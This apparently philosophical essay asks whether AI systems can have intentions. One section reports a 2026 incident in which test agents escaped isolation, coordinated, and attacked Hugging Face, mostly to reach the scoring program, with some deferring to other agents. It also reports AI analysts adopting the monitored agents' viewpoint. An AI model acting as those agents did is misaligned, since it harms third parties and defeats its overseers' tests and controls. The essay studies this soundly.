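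Counting unprompted actions doesn't show where they came from, either. *OpenLife* (2026) followed six agents that talked to people and to one another on Discord, a chat service, and found that "spontaneous" messages came to dominate. A message counted as spontaneous if nobody had written anything in the previous 15 minutes, so an answer sent 20 minutes after the last message would count even though a question had prompted it.

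### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident were after

In these experiments, people deliberately left the goal open. In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI gave a large number of agents a specific task in a cybersecurity test, and many pursued something else. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to find out why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt was on contract to it.

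AI analysts read the reasoning traces of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and tagged every motive the agents expressed. They found that 97 agents wanted information about the program that would score their work, or access to it, and 89 wanted to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. They also found a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials in 66, opportunistic exploration in 44, a direct assignment from another agent in 25, and a wish to help other agents in 21. When the analysts had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose interest in the scoring program for about 60 per cent.

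The investigators did not have time to check these tags carefully. They also noticed that their AI analysts, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Mother Jones' report on the investigation, *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), focused on this reliance on AI analysts. Reasoning traces also may not show what an agent acted on. The ranking of the motives is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

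The tags also cover only why agents joined, and agents that joined for the sake of the scorer often went on to help one another. Wijk and colleagues found that in most cases agents shared discoveries with no clear benefit to their own tasks. Some took part in experiments that were likely to make them fail. One agent with a large budget left hesitated to give up its chance of success, but other agents pressed it and it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another weighed a similar risk and backed out. Andrew Hall, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Mother Jones, thought this focus on collective over individual goals was one of the most striking parts of the report.

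### Subgoal, habit or final goal

Learning about the scorer looks like a subgoal, but in some cases it can't have been a subgoal of the assigned task, which was to break into a program using one specified weakness. A fault in the test made this impossible for many agents, and many of them had worked that out. Information about the scorer could only help these agents pass the test without doing the task.

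Passing and doing the task usually go together, as the coin and the right-hand wall did in CoinRun, but in the faulty tasks they did not. The agents' behaviour suggests that they were aiming to pass. Training that rewards high scores could have produced this aim, but so could the instructions, which warned that any other approach would fail. To help tell which, researchers could give agents the same impossible task, tell them that nobody will score it, and ask only for a report on whether the weakness can be used. If the agents reported that it couldn't, the mention of scoring in the original instructions probably mattered. If they looked for a scorer anyway, training would be the more likely source.

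Helping other agents is a better candidate for a new final goal, because an agent that expects to be shut down before it sees any benefit can't be helping as a means to its own success. But helping could also have been a habit, since one researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had received training in collaborating with other agents in certain cases. The agents may also have taken one another's messages for instructions, as one agent reasoned, "We should obey collective."

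It is also possible that training gave the agents the goal of getting tasks of this kind to pass, whoever was working on them. Helping another agent would then be a means to that goal, and "sacrifice" would be a misleading word for it. But the agents tended to prefer work that helped with their own tasks, which is evidence against this explanation.

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by experiment. To find out whether helping is a subgoal, they could guarantee that an agent passes its own task, then see whether it still helps the others. If it stops, it was probably helping in order to pass its own task. If it continues, they could arrange for the other agents to pass as well. An agent that helps out of habit might keep posting advice that nobody needs, while one that wants the others to succeed would have no reason to continue. Researchers could also block the usual way of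 helping. An agent that found an unfamiliar way to help, and gave up something else to do it, would be acting more as if the others' success were a final goal.

Researchers would need a separate investigation to find the source of the helping in training. METR has called for investigations of this kind, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that they would examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. If researchers compared versions of the model from before and after its training in collaboration, and only the later one helped, that would show that the helping came from this training. They would still need the other experiments to determine whether the training had produced a habit or a final goal.

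Nobody can currently run these experiments on most of the agents in the incident. About 95 per cent of them were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

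## Whether the question rests on a category error

Some philosophers think that asking whether a language model intends something is a category error, like asking whether the number seven is married. If they are right, no experiment could settle the question, because experiments can show what an agent is aiming at only if it makes sense to say that it aims at anything.

### Ryle's visitor

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term "category mistake". In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he imagined a visitor who tours Oxford's colleges, libraries and playing fields and then asks where the University is. The visitor thinks the University is one more building, when it is the way all these places work together. Ryle thought that philosophers who treat the mind as a thing separate from the body make the same mistake. They watch a person talk, plan and act, and then look for her mind as something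 else hidden behind all this.

Ryle gives little support to people who deny that machines can have intentions. He explained mental words largely by what people are disposed to do, so he might have accepted that a machine with the right dispositions has intentions. His charge of category error applies better to someone who agrees that an agent behaves exactly as if it intends to pass the tests, but still asks where in the network the intention is. A representational realist who asks this can reply that she is looking for an ordinary cause of the behaviour, as a doctor looks for the cause of a cough.

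Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Category Mistakes* treats Ryle's Oxford example as a borderline category mistake, because "Oxford University" can also stand for a place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* uses clearer cases, such as "the number two is blue" and "Saturday is in bed".

### False, senseless or indeterminate

Someone who rejects the sentence "the model intends to finish the task" could mean that it is false. Its denial would then be true, and we could ask what the model would need for the sentence to be true. Or they could mean that the sentence is senseless, like "Saturday is in bed", so that nothing the model acquired could make it true. The sentence could also be indeterminate, like "Harry is bald" when Harry's hair is thinning. That sentence makes sense, but the meaning of "bald" doesn't settle whether it is true, even if we know exactly how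 many hairs Harry has.

People often confuse the view that "language models have intentions" is false with the view that it is senseless. One way to tell these views apart is to look at the denial, since anyone who finds a sentence senseless should be just as uncomfortable with its denial. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "the number two isn't blue" is odd in the same way as "the number two is blue". But most sceptics readily say that language models don't intend anything, and they expect us to accept this as a plain truth. If so, they think the original sentence is false.

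Whether a sentence sounds like a category mistake also depends on what the speakers assume. "The priest is pregnant" sounds bizarre to people who assume that all priests are men, but not to people who know women priests. "The program intends to finish" might likewise sound absurd only because we assume that programs are a certain kind of thing, and that assumption could be wrong.

Some philosophers have doubted that category mistakes are senseless. W. V. Quine dismissed the idea as "a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences", and on his view "Saturday is in bed" is simply false. Even then, if the meaning of "intend" rules out every machine, we can know without research that any sentence saying a machine intends something is false, so experiments on the payroll agent would still be pointless.

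### Wittgenstein's cat

The best-known argument for such a rule comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He wrote that we can say something has sensations, sees, is deaf or is conscious only if it is a living human being or behaves like one. Peter Hacker's chapter *Only of a Human Being and What Behaves like a Human Being* (2024) explains that this is weaker than behaviourism. It allows that a patient completely paralysed by a drug may feel pain without showing it. On Hacker's reading, Wittgenstein's claim is about what it makes sense to say. We understand the word "pain" through the ways creatures can express pain, so we can't apply it to something for which no behaviour would count as expressing pain.

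Intention isn't on Wittgenstein's list, but elsewhere in the book he gave a cat stalking a bird as an example of the natural expression of an intention. He also held that an intention depends on its surroundings, since nobody could intend to play chess if the game did not exist.

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and Hacker built on these remarks in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They objected to scientists who write that the brain decides or believes, arguing that a person decides with the help of her brain. They called this the "mereological fallacy", the mistake of crediting a part with what only the whole can do, such as saying that a clock's face alone tells the time.

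This is a useful warning against saying that the "rabbit" feature in Claude intends to end the line with a rhyme, but it doesn't rule out intentions in the whole coding agent, with its harness, files and tools. To rule those out, Bennett and Hacker need the further claim that only living creatures behave in the ways that give "intend" its meaning. They could say that the cat's crouch, stillness and sudden rush belong to the life of an animal that eats birds, and that a program editing a file has no such life. But Wittgenstein allowed for whatever *behaves like* a living human being, and an agent that abandons a failed repair and tries another behaves rather like a programmer, though it has no face or hands. He didn't specify how much resemblance is enough, and that is harder to decide now than it was in 1953 because these systems have advanced.

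### Rules, correction and the missing subject

The strongest recent version of the argument, in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), applies Wittgenstein's discussion of rules to language models and doesn't depend on biology. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add two, continues correctly up to 1000, and then writes 1004, 1008 and 1012. The pupil insists that he is continuing in the same way. Nothing he has written so far shows which rule he was following, and a formula in his head would need interpreting too. Wittgenstein's readers disagree about what the example shows, but *Asymmetric Communication* takes it to show that correctness depends on a shared practice in which people use words, correct one another and adjust. On this view, understanding is a status that someone has within the practice, and treating it as a property inside a system is a category mistake in Ryle's sense.

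The paper is about understanding, but we can extend its argument to intention. When a woman says "I'll be there at six", her friends can hold her to it, and she owes them an apology if she forgets. If this accountability is part of what makes her words express an intention, a model does not form an intention just by printing the same words, whatever happens in its layers.

Even so, this argument better supports the view that it is false to say an AI system has intentions than the view that it is senseless. It makes sense to say that a man who has won no election isn't the mayor. The argument also leaves open how far AI systems take part in the practice, because users do correct coding agents, and the agents do adjust. If a user writes "you said you'd leave the library alone" and the agent restores the old version and doesn't touch it for the rest of the job, the agent is taking part in a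 small piece of the practice. Wittgenstein's cat also counts against the argument, because it intends to catch the bird even though nobody holds it to its word.

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) also draws on Ryle but focuses on the subject of "the AI intends" instead of the verb. "The AI" could refer to the network's weights, which can serve thousands of users at once, to one session, or to a larger arrangement of models, memory and tools, yet people ask what it intends as if it named a single thing. The paper argues that we need a hypothesis about which of these we mean before we can say what it intends, though evidence may then lead us to revise that hypothesis.

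Suppose the payroll agent writes "don't touch the library until Friday" in its notes, and overnight the company replaces the agent's language model with another company's. The new model reads the notes and leaves the library alone. If anything kept a commitment, it was the larger system, since the original model was no longer running. The subject of "Can an AI system have intentions?" is therefore unclear, but that makes the question incomplete rather than senseless, and we can complete it by saying whether we mean the model or the larger system.

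### Fruit flies that decide

Carrie Figdor's *Pieces of Mind* (2018) answers Bennett and Hacker by examining how scientists use psychological words. Biologists write that fruit flies decide, plants communicate and neurons predict. Figdor considers whether such sentences are nonsense, metaphors or technical jargon, and argues that they are usually literal. On her view, scientists have discovered that more things have these capacities than we used to think, much as Galileo discovered that the Moon has mountains.

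Her best evidence comes from mathematical models. Psychologists often explain quick choices with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + vΔt + noise

Here x is the balance of evidence so far, v is the strength of the evidence and Δt is a short interval of time. The subject chooses one option if x rises to +a and the other if it falls to −a. When the evidence is weak, v is small, so x takes longer to reach a threshold and the noise more often pushes it to the wrong one. The model fits how people judge which way a cloud of dots is moving and how fruit flies choose between two concentrations of an odour. The flies take longer when the concentrations are closer. Figdor asks why we should insist that only the people are deciding when the same model explains both choices.

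Fitting a diffusion equation isn't enough to show that something makes decisions. Physicists developed the mathematics for drifting particles, and a speck of dust wandering between two plates can fit the equation without deciding anything. The fit has to be part of a larger resemblance to human decision-making, such as the fly's use of smell to find food. Reaching a threshold is also only a small part of intending, because it settles a choice but doesn't make the fly plan its later actions around the odour. Still, Figdor has a good answer to anyone who thinks the meaning of psychological words was fixed by their application to people. We would need to look for similar evidence about intention in AI agents, and we can't do that if we have ruled them out in advance.

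### Arguments from what machines lack

Many arguments against machine intentions rest on two premises, that intending requires some feature and that language models lack it. The feature might be a body, pleasure and pain, intrinsic intentionality or, in the argument from life, a metabolism. Cappelen and Dever (2025) call this the "game of lacks" in *Going Whole Hog*. A critic of these arguments can reply that models have the feature or that intending doesn't require it.

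Cappelen and Dever also argue in the opposite direction, starting from what they regard as an observation, that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. From this they infer the beliefs, goals and other states that a system must have to do so. ChatGPT's success is then evidence either that it has whatever sort of body understanding requires or that understanding doesn't require one. They likewise reject the claim that a model is "just" autocomplete, since a hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen but can still be used to buy lunch.

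In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recall that people credited ELIZA, a very simple 1960s chatbot, with understanding and empathy. Cappelen and Dever reply that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but survives long conversations with current models. Freire and colleagues answer that a better performance might only strengthen the illusion.

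When an argument can run in either direction, we have to ask which claim we are surer of. I may be surer that a chatbot answered my question than I am of any theory about what answering requires. Intention is a harder case, because no one can observe a commitment to leave a file alone until Friday in a single reply, so starting from observation works less well for plans than for answers.

Cappelen and Dever are more convincing when they warn against treating mistakes as proof that there is no mind. Children refuse to answer questions because an imaginary friend told them to, and nobody concludes that they have no plans or desires. So the payroll agent's occasional mistakes don't show that it intends nothing. This reasoning doesn't extend to an agent whose goal changes whenever the user rewords the request, because that agent may have no settled goal to pursue, even badly.

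### What ordinary speakers say

Ordinary speakers don't find "the robot intended it" baffling, as they should if it were like "the number two is blue". But they also talk about much simpler things as if they had intentions. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. Of the 34 people they asked simply to describe it, only one did so almost entirely in geometric terms. The others talked about chases, fights and escapes.

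In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Serena Marchesi and colleagues showed 106 people 34 picture stories about iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child. Each story came with a mechanical explanation and a mental one. If iCub leaned towards another player's cards, for example, it might have lost its balance or been trying to cheat. Participants chose between the explanations on a slider from 0 (entirely mechanical) to 100 (entirely mental). The average was about 40, so people tended to prefer the mechanical explanations but often found the mental ones attractive.

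When people rate a robot's mental states on a slider, their ratings don't show whether they mean them literally. Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer tested this with 513 participants in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021). Each read about a human, a group such as a company, or a robot that knowingly risked causing serious harm. Participants ascribed knowledge and desire to all three to a similar degree. Some could also say that the robot "knew" only in a metaphorical sense, but they mostly didn't. In a related experiment, *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), Kneer found that people were willing to say that a robot intended to deceive.

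More recent work suggests that such answers depend partly on who gives them. According to Freire and colleagues, Nicolas Spatola and his collaborators asked people to judge mental, human and spiritual interpretations of scenes with robots. A belief that objects can have spirits made East Asian participants readier to ascribe thought to the robots, but not emotion, while it made Western participants readier to ascribe emotion, but not thought.

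These studies count against the claim that "the robot intended it" is senseless in ordinary English. If competent speakers use a sentence, draw conclusions from it and decline to call it a metaphor, it has a use. A Wittgensteinian can object that confusion can be widespread, and Ryle thought that nearly everyone had absorbed the dualist's mistake. But anyone making this objection would need an argument that doesn't rest on how we ordinarily talk. The studies can't show that the sentence is true, since people can be sincere and wrong, as they were when they called whales fish. Participants in the experiments with stories also had to rely on the experimenters' description of the robot, so their answers are evidence about the word "intend" but very weak evidence about robots.

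### A cluster of features

Perhaps no single requirement determines whether a machine can intend something. Wittgenstein pointed out that board games, card games and ball games overlap in many ways without sharing one feature that makes them all games, and intention could be similar. Ordinary human intentions settle a choice, guide planning, survive distraction and show up in what people can say about their own actions. Because these features nearly always occur together in people, we have never had to decide which matter most.

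Williams used an approach of this kind when he scored function vectors against five marks of intention. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a profile for whole systems, made up of purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. By "intentionality" they mean behaving like something with intentions, not aboutness (the property of being about something). They think a system's scores depend on how its designers build it. A coding agent without a memory might score well on purpose and foresight within one session but badly on temporal commitment, and an engineer could raise its temporal commitment score by giving it a notes file.

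On this view, once we know which features the payroll agent has, there may be no further fact about whether it *really* intends to pass the tests. This indeterminacy differs from Harry's because baldness varies along one scale, whereas two agents could each have half the features of an intention and share none of them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly suggests asking which tasks a system can reliably do and what forms of agency we are crediting it with, instead of whether it has a mind.

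The phrase "intention-like in some respects" fits almost anything, including a thermostat, so it is useful only when someone says which respects. The features may also differ in importance. A state that guides planning and can concern next year, but never settles anything, seems more like a daydream than a partial intention. If commitment is essential, a system without it has no intentions at all. The cluster view is more persuasive about agents that have *some* commitment, enough to survive a distraction but not a rewording of the prompt.

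### Intentions for legal purposes

Sometimes people have to give a yes-or-no answer anyway. In 2013 the United States Supreme Court had to decide whether a floating house in Florida was a "vessel", because a city wanted to collect unpaid fees under maritime law, which applies to vessels. Boats had towed the house along the coast several times, but it had no engine or rudder. The court decided that it wasn't a vessel, because a reasonable observer wouldn't think that anyone had designed it to carry people or goods over water. The decision settled whether maritime law applied to the house without revealing a hidden fact about it.

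Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, recommends a similar attitude to language. He asks for which purposes it is useful to say that models speak, rather than whether they *really* do, and whether a proposed requirement for speech serves that purpose or only excludes machines by definition. He doesn't apply this approach to intentions, which he assumes models lack, but we can ask the same question about them, as lawyers already have.

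Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law uses intent to allocate responsibility and has never treated it as simply a report on someone's state of mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said it was a joke. The court held him to it because his words and conduct had reasonably led the buyer to think he was serious. Courts also convict companies of crimes that require intent, although a company has no mind. So a court can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose without deciding whether the system is conscious, and then hold the people behind it responsible.

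They propose five factors for courts to weigh. The table applies them to the payroll agent and shows whether each would also help a philosopher decide if the agent was settled on rewriting the library.

| Factor | The payroll agent | Evidence that it was settled on the rewrite? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The user asked for passing tests, and the agent chose to rewrite the library | Some, if it had other options |
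| Goal persistence | It tries again after a failed edit | Yes |
| Inducement of reliance | Its maker advertises it as a careful engineer | No |
| Opacity | Nobody can reconstruct why it rewrote the library | No |
| Deployment context | It works on software that pays staff | No |

As evidence of persistence, Gervais and Nay cite their own experiment, in which agents faced repeated failures. In fifty trials, no agent drifted from its objective, even when it gave up trying to carry it out. Under severe constraints, some agents switched programming languages or wrote their own encryption code, although nothing in their prompts had suggested doing so.

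The other three factors make sense only because the purpose is legal. If nobody can explain why an agent broke a report, it may be unfair to make the victim prove what some engineer intended, so a court has a reason to relax the requirement. But the lack of an explanation doesn't give a machine intentions. Gervais and Nay accept this, and say that the factors "do not establish intent metaphysically". They also accept that the same conduct can count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial.

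Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin compare AI programs to agents that lack intentions but create risks (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024). In their view, making liability depend on intention might leave nobody liable, so the law should instead hold the people who design and use these programs to suitable standards of conduct. In many cases this would lead to the same defendant paying the same damages, which suggests that the law can assign liability without settling whether AI systems have intentions. A commentary on Mondaq notes that no court has adopted the five factors as a test, and that California already stops defendants from escaping a civil claim by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

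### Whether it is a matter for the dictionary

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI system much more capable than people would pursue aims of its own and kill us in the process. They ask whether Stockfish, a chess program, "wants" to win, and reply, "That's between you and your dictionary." The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 3*, explains that when they say an AI wants something, they mean that it behaves as though it does, whether or not it has feelings. Such an AI steers towards an outcome, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change.

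*The Road to Wanting*, another part of the supplement, treats wanting as a matter of degree. A rock rolling downhill doesn't qualify, but one that kept changing course to avoid ravines would begin to. A thermostat qualifies slightly, though if its thermometer sticks at 67°F it will run the heating for ever. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre studied a wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow, inspects the burrow and then comes back for the cricket. When he moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and he could make her do this forty times. A wasp in another colony behaved more as if she wanted the cricket inside, because after two or three repetitions she pulled it straight in.

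*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a computer scientist's post on the blog Computational Complexity, objects that saying computers want things "substitutes metaphor for mechanism". It argues that a computer follows instructions and that any behaviour that looks goal-directed is a product of its training. Both points are true, but they rule out wanting only if nothing with a mechanism can want anything. One reader asked in the comments whether human brains do anything other than compute.

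A November 2025 essay in The Hinternet accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of predicting that machines will develop malign intentions and then, under pressure, retreating to the claim that it doesn't matter whether machines have any. The essayist thinks it does matter, because whether an AI system is conscious and really wants things affects what we should predict.

The chess engine Stockfish illustrates what is right about the category-error objection. If a grandmaster wants to win, we can predict not only that she will play good moves but also that she will sleep well before the match, study her opponent and, if she is unscrupulous, perhaps cheat. Stockfish does none of this. When analysing a game, it will find the best move for either side. Being very good at working out how to reach a goal is therefore different from pursuing it. The difference is more than verbal, because anyone who takes "Stockfish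 wants to win" in the everyday sense will predict things that don't happen.

But we can describe that difference without mentioning consciousness. We need to know whether the system looks for new means when the usual ones fail, whether it keeps the goal in new situations and whether it will give up anything else to achieve it. To show that consciousness matters as well, the essayist would have to find something that a conscious system does but an unconscious one with the same abilities doesn't. The essay quotes Descartes's list of what a thinking thing does, and Descartes did make a prediction of this kind. Freire and colleagues report that he thought no machine could match people's ability to arrange words to suit an endless variety of situations. Language models have cast serious doubt on that prediction. Either they have more of a mind than Descartes would have allowed, or using words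 well requires less of one than he thought.

Yudkowsky and Soares can also say that their argument doesn't need malice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have had no ill will towards it, and they broke in anyway because they wanted to learn about the scoring program, in whatever dictionary sense of "wanted" applies to them. A definition can't settle whether they would break in again if nobody were scoring them.
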